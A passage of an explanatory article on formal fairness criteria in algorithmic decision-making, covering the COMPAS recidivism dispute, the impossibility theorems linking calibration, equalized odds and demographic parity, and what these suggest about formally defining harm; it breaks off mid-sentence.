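# Conflicting formal definitions of fairness and what they suggest about defining harm

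## What does it mean to define fairness or harm formally?

A formal definition is a mathematical condition, exact enough that two people with the same data must agree on whether it holds. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly, have written dozens of such conditions for the word "fair". Calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity recur throughout the field. Computer scientists and statisticians have proved that these three conditions cannot all hold at once except in a few special cases, so anyone who wants a provably fair system must first choose among them. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have also proposed rival definitions of harm, some of them mathematical. Those definitions matter to anyone who hopes to prove that an AI system does no harm.

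### Why anyone wants a formal definition

A computer can optimise, test or prove only what somebody has written down. Software engineers call this written statement a specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on programming with AI agents, separates the specification, which describes what a program should do, from verification, which checks that the program does it. Testing checks the program against its specification on finitely many inputs and a proof covers every input, but both require a specification first. Training a system to be fair also requires a written definition of fairness. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) builds fairness into a learning algorithm by writing it as a list of equations that the finished system has to satisfy.

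A proof shows only that a program has the property written in its specification. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list and writes the specification "no item in the output is out of order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. *claimcheck* (2026) uses this example to explain that a proof can succeed and still leave the customer with a useless program, because the proof-checking software has access only to the specification and not to the English request behind it.

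*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote along with machine-checked proofs. One routine, in an encryption scheme named FrodoKEM, packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. All the proofs that the code would run without errors succeeded, and the smallest version passed its tests. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the fault.

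FrodoKEM has a published standard that a person can compare the specification with, but fairness has no such document. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of proofs about repairs to real software, states that no formal guarantee can establish that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language. This is a minor problem for sorting, because everyone agrees on the missing clause once somebody points it out, but competent people who looked at the same tool and the same data wrote different clauses for fairness.

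### The COMPAS dispute

The tool was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, now equivant. It scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing a new offence, which in practice means their risk of a new arrest. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The score draws on more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race. Courts have used it in decisions about bail and sentencing.

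In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article arguing that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they looked for a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some municipal offences, and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of higher risk. Among people with no new arrest, 44.85% of Black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, low scores were more common for white defendants (48%) than for Black defendants (28%).

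Northpointe analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Independent researchers also objected. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the accepted test of bias is whether people with the same score are re-arrested at the same rate in each group. COMPAS did reasonably well by that test. Among low scorers, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were re-arrested; among medium scorers, 53% and 56%; among high scorers, 73% and 75%. A month later, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) made the same comparison score by score in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of those who were white and 61% of those who were Black reoffended.

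Flores and colleagues objected to ProPublica's method of grouping medium scores with high ones. When they treated only "high" scores as a prediction of re-arrest, the share of people wrongly flagged fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. That gap is smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* had already pointed this out, reporting that under the stricter cutoff, Black defendants with no new offence were three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk.

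ProPublica did make one real mistake, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified. The reporters dropped people they had followed for less than two years, but only if those people had no new arrest. This left 998 re-arrested people in the file who should have been removed, and raised the overall two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction does not change the famous comparison of 45% with 23%, because that comparison counts only people with no new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect. But the mistake overstated the share of medium and high scorers who were re-arrested and understated the share of low scorers who were not.

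The main figures from both ProPublica and the company were sound, but the two disagreed about which figures measured fairness. A judge who sees a defendant's score wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend, and wants the answer not to depend on race. In its reply to the company, ProPublica took the perspective of the defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals". A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway.

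### The counts behind the rates

ProPublica's published counts are enough to compute all the quantities in the dispute. They include the 998 extra people, so they illustrate how the rates work but don't give good estimates of re-arrest in Broward County.

| Defendants | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
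| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Call a defendant "flagged" if the score is medium or high.

- The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property the tool predicts, here a new arrest. It is 1,901 out of 3,696 for Black defendants (51%) and 966 out of 2,454 for white defendants (39%).
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the tool flags: 805 out of 1,795 (45%) against 349 out of 1,488 (23%).
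- The true positive rate is the share of people with the property whom the tool flags: 1,369 out of 1,901 (72%) against 505 out of 966 (52%).
- Precision, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who truly have the property: 1,369 out of 2,174 (63%) against 505 out of 854 (59%).

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the 805 Black and 349 white defendants whom the tool flagged but who had no new arrest. The false positive rate divides each group's number by everyone in that group without a new arrest, which is a row of the table. Precision is the share of flagged people who did have a new arrest, so it is calculated from the column of flagged people. ProPublica based its argument on the rows, while Northpointe used the column. Some sources give the false positive rates as 42% and 22%, which come from a smaller sample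 of about 5,000 people.

### Three criteria for fairness

Each side's argument relies on a criterion, a precise condition proposed as a definition or test of fairness. Let $A$ be a person's group, let $Y=1$ if the person truly has the property and $Y=0$ if not, let $S$ be the score, and let $\hat{Y}=1$ if the tool flags the person. Then $\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=v, A=a)$ is the share of people in group $a$ with score $v$ who have the property.

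Calibration within groups is the condition closest to Northpointe's defence. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, state it for scores that are themselves probabilities. Among people with score $v$, a share $v$ must have the property, in every group:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=v, A=a) = v \quad \text{for every score } v \text{ and group } a.$$

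Calibration within groups is meant to address the complaint that the same score can mean different things for different people. If a score of 0.6 corresponded to a 60% re-arrest rate in one racial group and 40% in another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so they can satisfy only a weaker version of the condition. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this version, which requires the re-arrest rate at each score to be the same in both groups, whatever that rate is. The two versions differ mostly in labeling, since a score of 7 could be replaced with a probability such as 0.6.

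When the output is a plain yes or no, the related condition is equal precision:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=0) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=1).$$

COMPAS comes close to equal precision, at 63% and 59% in the two groups. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score does not guarantee equal precision. If most flagged people in one group have scores of 9 or 10 and most in the other have scores of 5 or 6, precision will differ even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

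Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

Morgan and Pass (2019) observe in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* that this is the general form of ProPublica's complaint. People who will not reoffend have done nothing to earn a high score, and if such people receive high scores more often in one group, the tool's mistakes harm that group more. COMPAS fails on both rates, with a gap of about 20 percentage points on each. Hardt and his co-authors mostly had loans in mind, where $\hat{Y}=1$ is the outcome the applicant wants. A false positive there is a loan to somebody who will default, whereas in the COMPAS case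 it is suspicion of somebody who will not reoffend, so it is worth checking which outcome a given paper counts as positive.

Demographic parity ignores the truth about individuals altogether. It requires the tool to flag or select the same share of every group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

Demographic parity is violated when one group gets less of something good, or more of something bad, than another, whatever the explanation. American employment regulators apply a looser version, the "four-fifths rule", which requires the selection rate for every race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, which is far from parity.

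Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is a poor definition of fairness for two reasons, both drawn from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, an employer could satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another at the same rate. Second, when base rates differ between groups, a tool that predicted every outcome perfectly would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds. Chouldechova accepts that demographic parity suits hiring and admissions but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

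However, it has the advantage of not using $Y$, which in the COMPAS data records arrests rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may produce more arrests for the same conduct. Calibration and equalized odds both treat the arrest record as the truth, so a tool could satisfy either perfectly and still reproduce any bias in that record.

All three definitions require an auditor to estimate these shares from a sample. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) objects that auditors commonly compare single estimates with a fixed threshold. In small groups those estimates vary widely by chance, so an auditor can mistake noise for unfairness.

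This is troubling because a designer cannot, in general, satisfy all the criteria together when base rates differ, as Kleinberg and his co-authors and, separately, Chouldechova proved. Chouldechova also cautions readers about what such a proof shows, since fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A criterion is an attempt to capture part of that concept, and it can fail to do so even when the mathematics is correct.

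### From fairness to harm

The concept of harm is at least as important as fairness. Doctors undertake to avoid it, courts award compensation for it, and much of AI policy consists of rules about which harms a developer has to foresee or prevent. Defining harm formally requires a few more ideas. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. A baseline is the point of comparison for that outcome, such as the result of a default action, a default level of utility, or the person's earlier state. Many definitions also depend on how the same person would have fared if the decision-maker had acted differently.

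Whether a COMPAS score harmed a defendant can depend on the baseline for comparison. Suppose a judge sees a high score and keeps in jail a defendant who would have committed no offence if released. The defendant is worse off than if the judge had released them, but little has changed since the day before the hearing, which they also spent in jail. If the judge would have refused release even without the score, it is unclear whether the score harmed the defendant.

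People can understand the facts and still give different answers here, as ProPublica and Northpointe did. Formal definitions of harm may turn out like those of fairness, with several conditions that each address a real complaint but provably cannot all be met together. Or the definitions could agree in most cases that matter, or one could be better than its rivals. To judge which outcome is most likely, we need to know exactly why the fairness criteria conflict.

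## Why can calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity not all hold at once?

All three criteria are conditions on the same counts: how many people in each group have the property, and how many people with and without it the tool flags. A group's base rate limits which combinations of these counts are possible. When groups have different base rates, their limits differ, and school algebra is enough to prove that the criteria conflict. The problem is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that these could not all hold together.

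### Equal precision and equalized odds

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the high-rate group, 500 people will reoffend (a base rate of 50%), and in the low-rate group, 200 will (20%). The tool has a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups.

In the high-rate group, the tool flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 400 make up 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total. The other 100 are among the 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20%. In the low-rate group, the tool flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 200 people in total. The other 40 are among the 800 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 5%. Demographic parity fails too, since the tool flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

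The same steps work for any numbers. Say a group has $N$ members and a base rate of $p$. Then $pN$ people have the property, and the tool correctly flags $pN$ times the true positive rate. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ mistaken ones; at 80% precision, that is one mistake for every four correct flags. Multiplying the two gives the number of mistaken flags, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people without the property gives the false positive rate:

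$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{true positive rate}.$$

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that a member of the group has the property. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ by the same factor as their odds. In the example, the odds are 1 and 1/4, so the false positive rates differ by a factor of four.

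The factor is smaller for COMPAS. In ProPublica's counts, the odds of a new arrest were 1,901 to 1,795 for Black defendants and 966 to 1,488 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, COMPAS would therefore have had a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. Differing base rates account for much of the gap, but COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants, which widened it, and slightly higher precision, which narrowed it. The results are similar for a smaller sample of 5,278 defendants in Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a university course chapter, where the base rates imply a ratio of 1.71 and the actual ratio is 1.92.

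The gap in false positive rates matters most when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova shows that if flagged defendants get a longer sentence, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in the two groups differ by the extra time multiplied by that gap. If a flag adds a year in the two-group example, people who will not reoffend serve an average of 0.2 extra years in the high-rate group and 0.05 in the low-rate group.

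A designer can equalize two of the three rates and let the third differ. The results of each choice in the example are below, with the high-rate group's figure first.

| Rates made equal | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision and true positive rate | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 50% / 20% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 80% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 5% / 5% | 12.5% / 20% |
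| True and false positive rates | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 32% |

Lowering the high-rate group's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision would equalize both measures, but the tool would then miss 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders. Raising the low-rate group's rate to 20% instead is impossible, because 160 mistaken flags at 80% precision would require 640 correct ones, and that group has only 200 reoffenders. Chouldechova found a similar tradeoff for COMPAS. With precision for Black defendants set to the white figure of 59%, matching the white false positive rate would mean missing about 70% of Black defendants who were re-arrested, compared with the 28% COMPAS actually missed.

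Under equalized odds, the problem is instead that flags are less accurate in the low-rate group. If the tool flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders in the low-rate group and 160 of the 800 people who will not reoffend. Only 50% of the flags in that group are correct, compared with 80% in the high-rate group.

Under the identity, a tool can have the same precision, true positive rate and false positive rate in groups with different base rates if it has no false positives (or, uselessly, no true positives), as Smola and Smola show. Stanford MS&E 125 is therefore too strict in listing only two exceptions, equal base rates and a classifier that never errs. Suppose the tool flags only the most obvious cases, 100 people in the high-rate group and 40 in the low-rate group, and all of them reoffend. Its precision is 100%, its true positive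 rate 20% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, even though it misses most reoffenders.

However, that cautious tool is not calibrated. Among the people it does not flag, 44% of the high-rate group (400 of 900) and 17% of the low-rate group (160 of 960) reoffend. Calibration applies to unflagged people as well, unlike equal precision, so its conflict with equalized odds is harder to avoid.

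### Calibration and equalized odds

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the conflict for scores. Equalized odds concerns yes-or-no decisions, so they replaced it with two conditions on average scores. "Balance for the positive class" requires people who have the property to receive the same average score in both groups, and "balance for the negative class" requires the same for people who lack it. These conditions are weaker than requiring equal error rates at every possible cutoff, so proving that even the averages cannot match is a stronger result.

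The first step of the proof is that calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$. If ten people in the group have a score of 0.3, calibration requires three of them to have the property, and their scores also add up to three. The same is true at every score, so the group's scores add up to the number of people in it with the property. Dividing both totals by the size of the group gives the average score and the base rate.

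Now let $x$ be the average score of people with the property and $y$ the average score of people without it. By the balance conditions, $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups. A share $p$ of the group averages $x$ and the remaining $1-p$ averages $y$, so

$$px + (1-p)y = p.$$

For the high-rate group, with $p=0.5$, this simplifies to $x+y=1$. For the low-rate group, with $p=0.2$, it simplifies to $x+4y=1$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $3y=0$, so $y=0$ and $x=1$.

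Any two different base rates between 0 and 1 give the same answer. Rearranging the equation gives $(1-p)y = p(1-x)$. If $x$ were less than 1, we could divide and get

$$\frac{y}{1-x} = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where the left side is the same for both groups and the right side is not. So $x$ must be 1, and then $y$ must be 0. Since no score is above 1 or below 0, everyone with the property has a score of exactly 1 and everyone without it has a score of exactly 0. The tool predicts perfectly.

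Kleinberg and colleagues prove in Theorem 1.1 that if some way of assigning scores satisfies calibration within groups and both balance conditions, then either the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Perfect prediction requires that, among people whose records look identical to the tool, either all have the property or none do. They also prove a version of the theorem for conditions that hold only approximately.

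When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all the conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving everybody the base rate as their score meets every condition but doesn't distinguish between people. A more informative calibrated score can still violate equalized odds. If the tool has better data on one group, people with the property will get higher average scores in that group than in the other, and people without it will get lower ones.

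The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a human judge who estimates probabilities faces the same limit as an algorithm. Letting the tool use race or assigning some of the scores at random does not remove this limit.

A useful calibrated score is easy to build in the two-group example. The tool with 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate can give a score of 0.8 to everyone it flags. It can give unflagged people 0.2 in the high-rate group, where 100 out of 500 will reoffend, and 0.05 in the low-rate group, where 40 out of 800 will. Each score then matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it in each group. Reoffenders have similar average scores, 0.68 in the high-rate group and 0.65 in the low-rate group. But people who will not reoffend average 0.32 in the high-rate group and about 0.09 in the low-rate group.

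A designer could remove the small gap between the two groups' reoffenders by picking a random sixth of the high-rate group and giving them all the group's base rate, 0.5, as their score. The scores would still be calibrated, and reoffenders would average 0.65 in both groups. But this would discard information about those people and raise the average for non-reoffenders in the high-rate group from 0.32 to 0.35, further from the low-rate group's 0.09. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports that calibration is hard to combine even with a much looser version of equalized odds, which requires only a weighted sum of the error rates to match between groups.

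Theorem 1.1 concerns a single output, but many systems produce both a score and a decision based on it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the theorem by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates. Both conditions can hold in the example if the high-rate group keeps its scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and the data divide the low-rate group into 320 people, of whom 160 will reoffend, and 680 people, of whom 40 will reoffend. The 320 get a score of 0.5 and the 680 get about 0.06. These scores are calibrated, and a cutoff of 0.4 flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups.

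This works for a designer who wants only those two properties, but both theorems still hold. The average scores of non-reoffenders still differ between the groups. Precision is 80% in one group and 50% in the other, so an official who sees only the flag, and not the score, cannot interpret it the same way for everyone.

### Demographic parity and the other two criteria

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds because the share of people a tool flags depends on how many of them have the property. Writing the true positive rate as $t$ and the false positive rate as $f$, the share flagged is

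$$pt + (1-p)f = f + p(t-f).$$

Under equalized odds, $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, so the shares flagged differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by $t-f$. With $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, the tool flags 50% of the high-rate group and 32% of the low-rate group, a difference of $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or $t=f$. A tool with $t=f$ flags people at the same rate whether or not they will reoffend, so its flags provide no information about reoffending.

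Suppose a court required the tool to flag exactly 350 people in each group. A perfect predictor would also flag 700 people in total, but it would break the rule by flagging 500 in the high-rate group and 200 in the low-rate group. To follow the rule, it would have to leave out 150 reoffenders in the high-rate group and flag 150 people in the low-rate group who would not reoffend, making 300 mistakes among 2,000 people. The true positive rates would be 70% in the high-rate group and 100% in the low-rate group, and the false positive rates would be zero and 19%, so equalized odds would fail.

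To satisfy equalized odds as well, the tool would have to flag 35% of reoffenders and 35% of non-reoffenders in each group, as a lottery would on average. It would then misclassify 910 people. Flagging nobody also satisfies both criteria and misclassifies only 700. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, any tool satisfying both has an error rate at least as high as the overall share of the rarer outcome. Here that share is 35%, so no such tool can do better than flagging nobody.

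*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) proves that demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold for an informative tool when more than two outcomes are possible, but only under strict conditions. Suppose, for example, that borrowers either repay early, repay on time or default, and that two groups default equally often but one has more early repayers. A tool that predicts defaults but cannot separate early from punctual repayment can satisfy both criteria, because the groups differ only in something that does not affect its predictions. Grazioso and colleagues expect these conditions to be exceedingly rare in real data. Having more outcomes helps much less with the conflict between equalized odds and calibration. The paper's proof of that conflict works for any number of outcomes, as long as the tool sometimes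 gives the same prediction to people with every possible outcome.

Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, and demographic parity for scores requires those averages to match, so both can hold only when the groups have the same base rate. Perfect prediction doesn't remove this conflict, since perfect scores in the example average 0.5 in the high-rate group and 0.2 in the low-rate group.

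Demographic parity is again easier to combine with equal precision than with calibration. A tool could flag 200 people in each group, 160 of whom would reoffend, and satisfy both demographic parity and equal precision. It would catch 32% of reoffenders in the high-rate group and 80% in the low-rate group. Among the unflagged people, 42.5% of the high-rate group and 5% of the low-rate group would reoffend, a difference that calibration would rule out.

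Smola and Smola put the three conflicts into one theorem. For two possible outcomes and unequal base rates, it gives the following exceptions.

| Criteria | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Calibration and equalized odds | Only perfect predictions |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Demographic parity and calibration | None |

In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined which of six common fairness measures, including demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal overall accuracy, can be combined. They found 12 combinations that can hold together but can't be extended with another measure from the list. Seven are pairs and five are triples, so in general no four of the six can hold at once.

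### What the proofs take as given

These proofs apply only once someone has chosen the groups, and a different choice can create or remove a conflict. Suppose the high-rate group consists of 500 men with a base rate of 70% and 500 women with a base rate of 30%, which makes its overall base rate 50%. The criteria could all hold between this group and another with the same overall rate, while conflicting between the men and the women.

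Comparing only people with similar records does not necessarily remove the conflict, because Chouldechova's identity holds within any subset of defendants and base rates can differ there too. Among defendants scored by COMPAS who had no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

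The proofs also treat base rates as fixed. That is reasonable for the designer of a risk tool, who has no direct control over how many people reoffend, but other people may be able to change that number. Suppose a support programme cut reoffending in the high-rate group from 50% to 20%, the same as in the other group. A tool with 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups would then have a false positive rate of 5% in both. It would flag 20% of each group, and 5% of the unflagged people in each would reoffend. The tool would meet every criterion discussed here and still be useful.

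Finally, the proofs assume that the labels are correct. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some of the people whom the COMPAS data count as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but police arrest every reoffender in one group and only 40% in the other. The arrest records then show base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the example. A tool that predicted actual reoffending perfectly would flag 500 people in each group. An auditor who checked its predictions against arrests would find a precision of 100% in one group and 40% in the other, with false positive rates of zero and 37.5%. By these figures, the perfect tool would violate calibration and equalized odds and satisfy only demographic parity. The theorems would still be correct about the arrest records, but the difference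 in base rates that causes the conflict would come entirely from policing.

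## How much conflict remains when the criteria need only hold approximately?

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, which few people expect from real data. A court, for example, might accept false positive rates of 20% and 22% for two groups. Allowing small gaps removes some of the conflict, but how much depends on the base rates, the tool's accuracy and the choice of criteria.

### The approximate theorem

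Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result, Theorem 1.2. Suppose a score meets calibration within groups and both balance conditions to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$. Then either the two base rates differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or people with the property have an average score of at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$ in both groups, where

$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right).$$

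$f(\varepsilon)$ goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so near-perfect fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But the square root makes $f$ shrink slowly. A tolerance of 1% gives $f=0.105$, and 5% gives $f=0.32$. The base rates in the two-group example, 50% and 20%, differ by 0.30, which is less than 0.32, so the theorem rules out nothing in that example at a tolerance of 5%.

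That is because the bound is loose, not because the conflict is mild. Suppose the scores in the example are exactly calibrated, and the two groups may differ by up to 0.05 in the average score of reoffenders and by up to 0.05 in the average score of non-reoffenders. The equation $px+(1-p)y=p$ then requires reoffenders to average at least 0.92 in the high-rate group and 0.87 in the low-rate group. With the useful score built earlier, those averages were only 0.68 and 0.65. When base rates are this far apart, a tool must be very accurate for its violations of the criteria to be small.

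### An identity for the size of the violations

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) give an equation for how much a score violates the conditions. They assume that the score is calibrated over the whole population, a weaker condition than calibration within each group because errors in the two groups can cancel out.

Their derivation splits the gap in base rates into two parts. One is the gap between the groups' average scores. The other is miscalibration, a difference in outcomes between groups among people with the same score. The gap in average scores also has two parts. One arises because people with the property tend to score higher, and one group has more of them. The other is imbalance, meaning that people with the same outcome get different average scores in different groups.

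Let $d$ be the average score of everyone with the property minus the average score of everyone without it. Then $d$ is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one. A share $d$ of the base-rate gap reflects real differences in outcomes that the score detects, and the remaining $1-d$ must appear as miscalibration or imbalance. In the two-group example, reoffenders average 0.67 and everyone else averages 0.18, so $d$ is 0.49 and about half of the base-rate gap appears as miscalibration or imbalance.

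For a score that is calibrated overall, $1-d$ is proportional to the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $(S-Y)^2$. This gives the identity in its final form:

$$w_1B_1 + w_0B_0 + \sum_v w_vC_v = \text{MSE}\times\big[\Pr(A=1\mid Y=1)-\Pr(A=1\mid Y=0)\big].$$

Here $B_1$ is the gap between groups in the average score of people with the property, $B_0$ is the same gap for people without it, and $C_v$ is the gap between groups in the share of people with score $v$ who have the property. Each weight $w$ is the share of the population in that category, multiplied by the two groups' shares of the category. A score that only one group receives therefore has a weight of zero. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If every violation is zero, the budget must be zero, which means perfect prediction or equal base rates. The exact theorem of Kleinberg and his co-authors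 is therefore a special case.

The identity lets us compare two tools from the previous section, the calibrated score and the yes-or-no tool that satisfies equalized odds by flagging 80% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in each group. Elzayn and Goldin convert such flags into scores by giving each person the overall reoffending rate of people with the same result, here 0.68 for flagged people and 0.12 for the rest.

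| | Calibrated score | Equalized-odds tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean squared error | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| Imbalance among reoffenders | 0.002 | 0 |
| Imbalance among non-reoffenders | 0.036 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.050 |
| Total | 0.038 | 0.050 |

Switching to the equalized-odds tool removes all the imbalance but adds a larger amount of miscalibration, because the tool is less accurate for the low-rate group. If its accuracy had been the same, the switch would have replaced imbalance with miscalibration without changing the weighted total.

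The same calculation on ProPublica's COMPAS counts gives a total of 0.026. Gaps in error rates make up 56% of it, and the other 44% comes from differences in what the labels mean, mainly the six-point gap in re-arrest rates between Black and white defendants with low scores. Removing these seemingly small differences in meaning would have widened the gaps in error rates. If COMPAS had flagged the same number of people with the same overall precision, and each label had implied the same re-arrest rate in both groups, its true positive rates would have been 79% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and its false positive rates would have been 51% and 16%. In ProPublica's data, both gaps are roughly 20 points.

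A more accurate score has a smaller budget, so Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. Greater accuracy lowers the minimum that the identity sets for the combined size of the violations, but it doesn't necessarily reduce each violation. The terms in the identity can be positive or negative, so a large gap against one group can cancel a large gap against the other. A more accurate score could therefore have a smaller total and still treat non-reoffenders in one group worse than before.

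Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model, with varying numbers of features, on COMPAS and three other standard datasets covering income, credit and bank marketing. The measured violations closely followed the predicted total. Existing methods for making models fairer mostly reduced one violation while increasing another, and often increased the total by reducing accuracy.

The conflict can vanish when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. Suppose a tool predicts people's income rank on a scale from 0 to 1, but can tell only which half they are in. It gives everyone in the bottom half a score of 0.25 and everyone in the top half 0.75. One group has more members in the top half, but within each half the two groups have the same spread of incomes. The scores are then calibrated in both groups, and people with the same income always get the same score, even though the groups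 differ and the predictions are crude. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility returns if a group's share of the population rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because the score jumps by 0.5 at the midpoint.

### Calibration with one error rate

A designer who insists on calibration might settle for equalizing only the kind of error that matters most. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that such a designer can equalize false positives, false negatives, or a single weighted sum of the two, but that equalizing two different weighted sums requires perfect prediction. The paper measures false positives by the average score of people without the property, and false negatives by how far the average score of people with the property falls short of 1.

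The method randomly selects some members of the better-served group and replaces their real scores with their group's base rate. Earlier, this method gave a random sixth of the high-rate group a score of 0.5. It works only if the worse-served group's errors are no larger than the errors the better-served group would have if everyone in it received the base rate.

In the two-group example, non-reoffenders' scores average 0.32 in the high-rate group and 0.09 in the low-rate group. Withholding information from the tool can raise the low-rate group's average, but only to 0.20 if the scores stay calibrated. That is the score everyone in the group would get if the tool had no information about individuals. The designer can therefore equalize the average scores of reoffenders but not those of non-reoffenders.

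The paper found the same obstacle in the COMPAS data, where equalizing false positives was infeasible. On income data, equalizing false negatives between men and women was possible but widened the gap in false positives. Only the heart disease data needed little adjustment, because the weighted error rates for middle-aged and older patients were already similar. That weighting counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm.

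Even where the method works, it gives randomly chosen people worse predictions and does not improve predictions for the group that had more errors. The authors prove that no other calibrated method can achieve equality with fewer errors unless the predictions themselves improve. They suggest that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better than seeking a compromise.

### Small tolerances on real data

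Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) report the most optimistic results in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argue that practitioners usually accept differences of a few percentage points between rates, and ask how many combinations of rates then become possible.

They have an exact formula for tools that must have similar false positive rates, false negative rates (the share of people with the property whom the tool misses) and overall accuracy in both groups. If each may differ by up to $\gamma$ and the base rates differ by $D$, the share of all pairs of false positive and false negative rates that are allowed is

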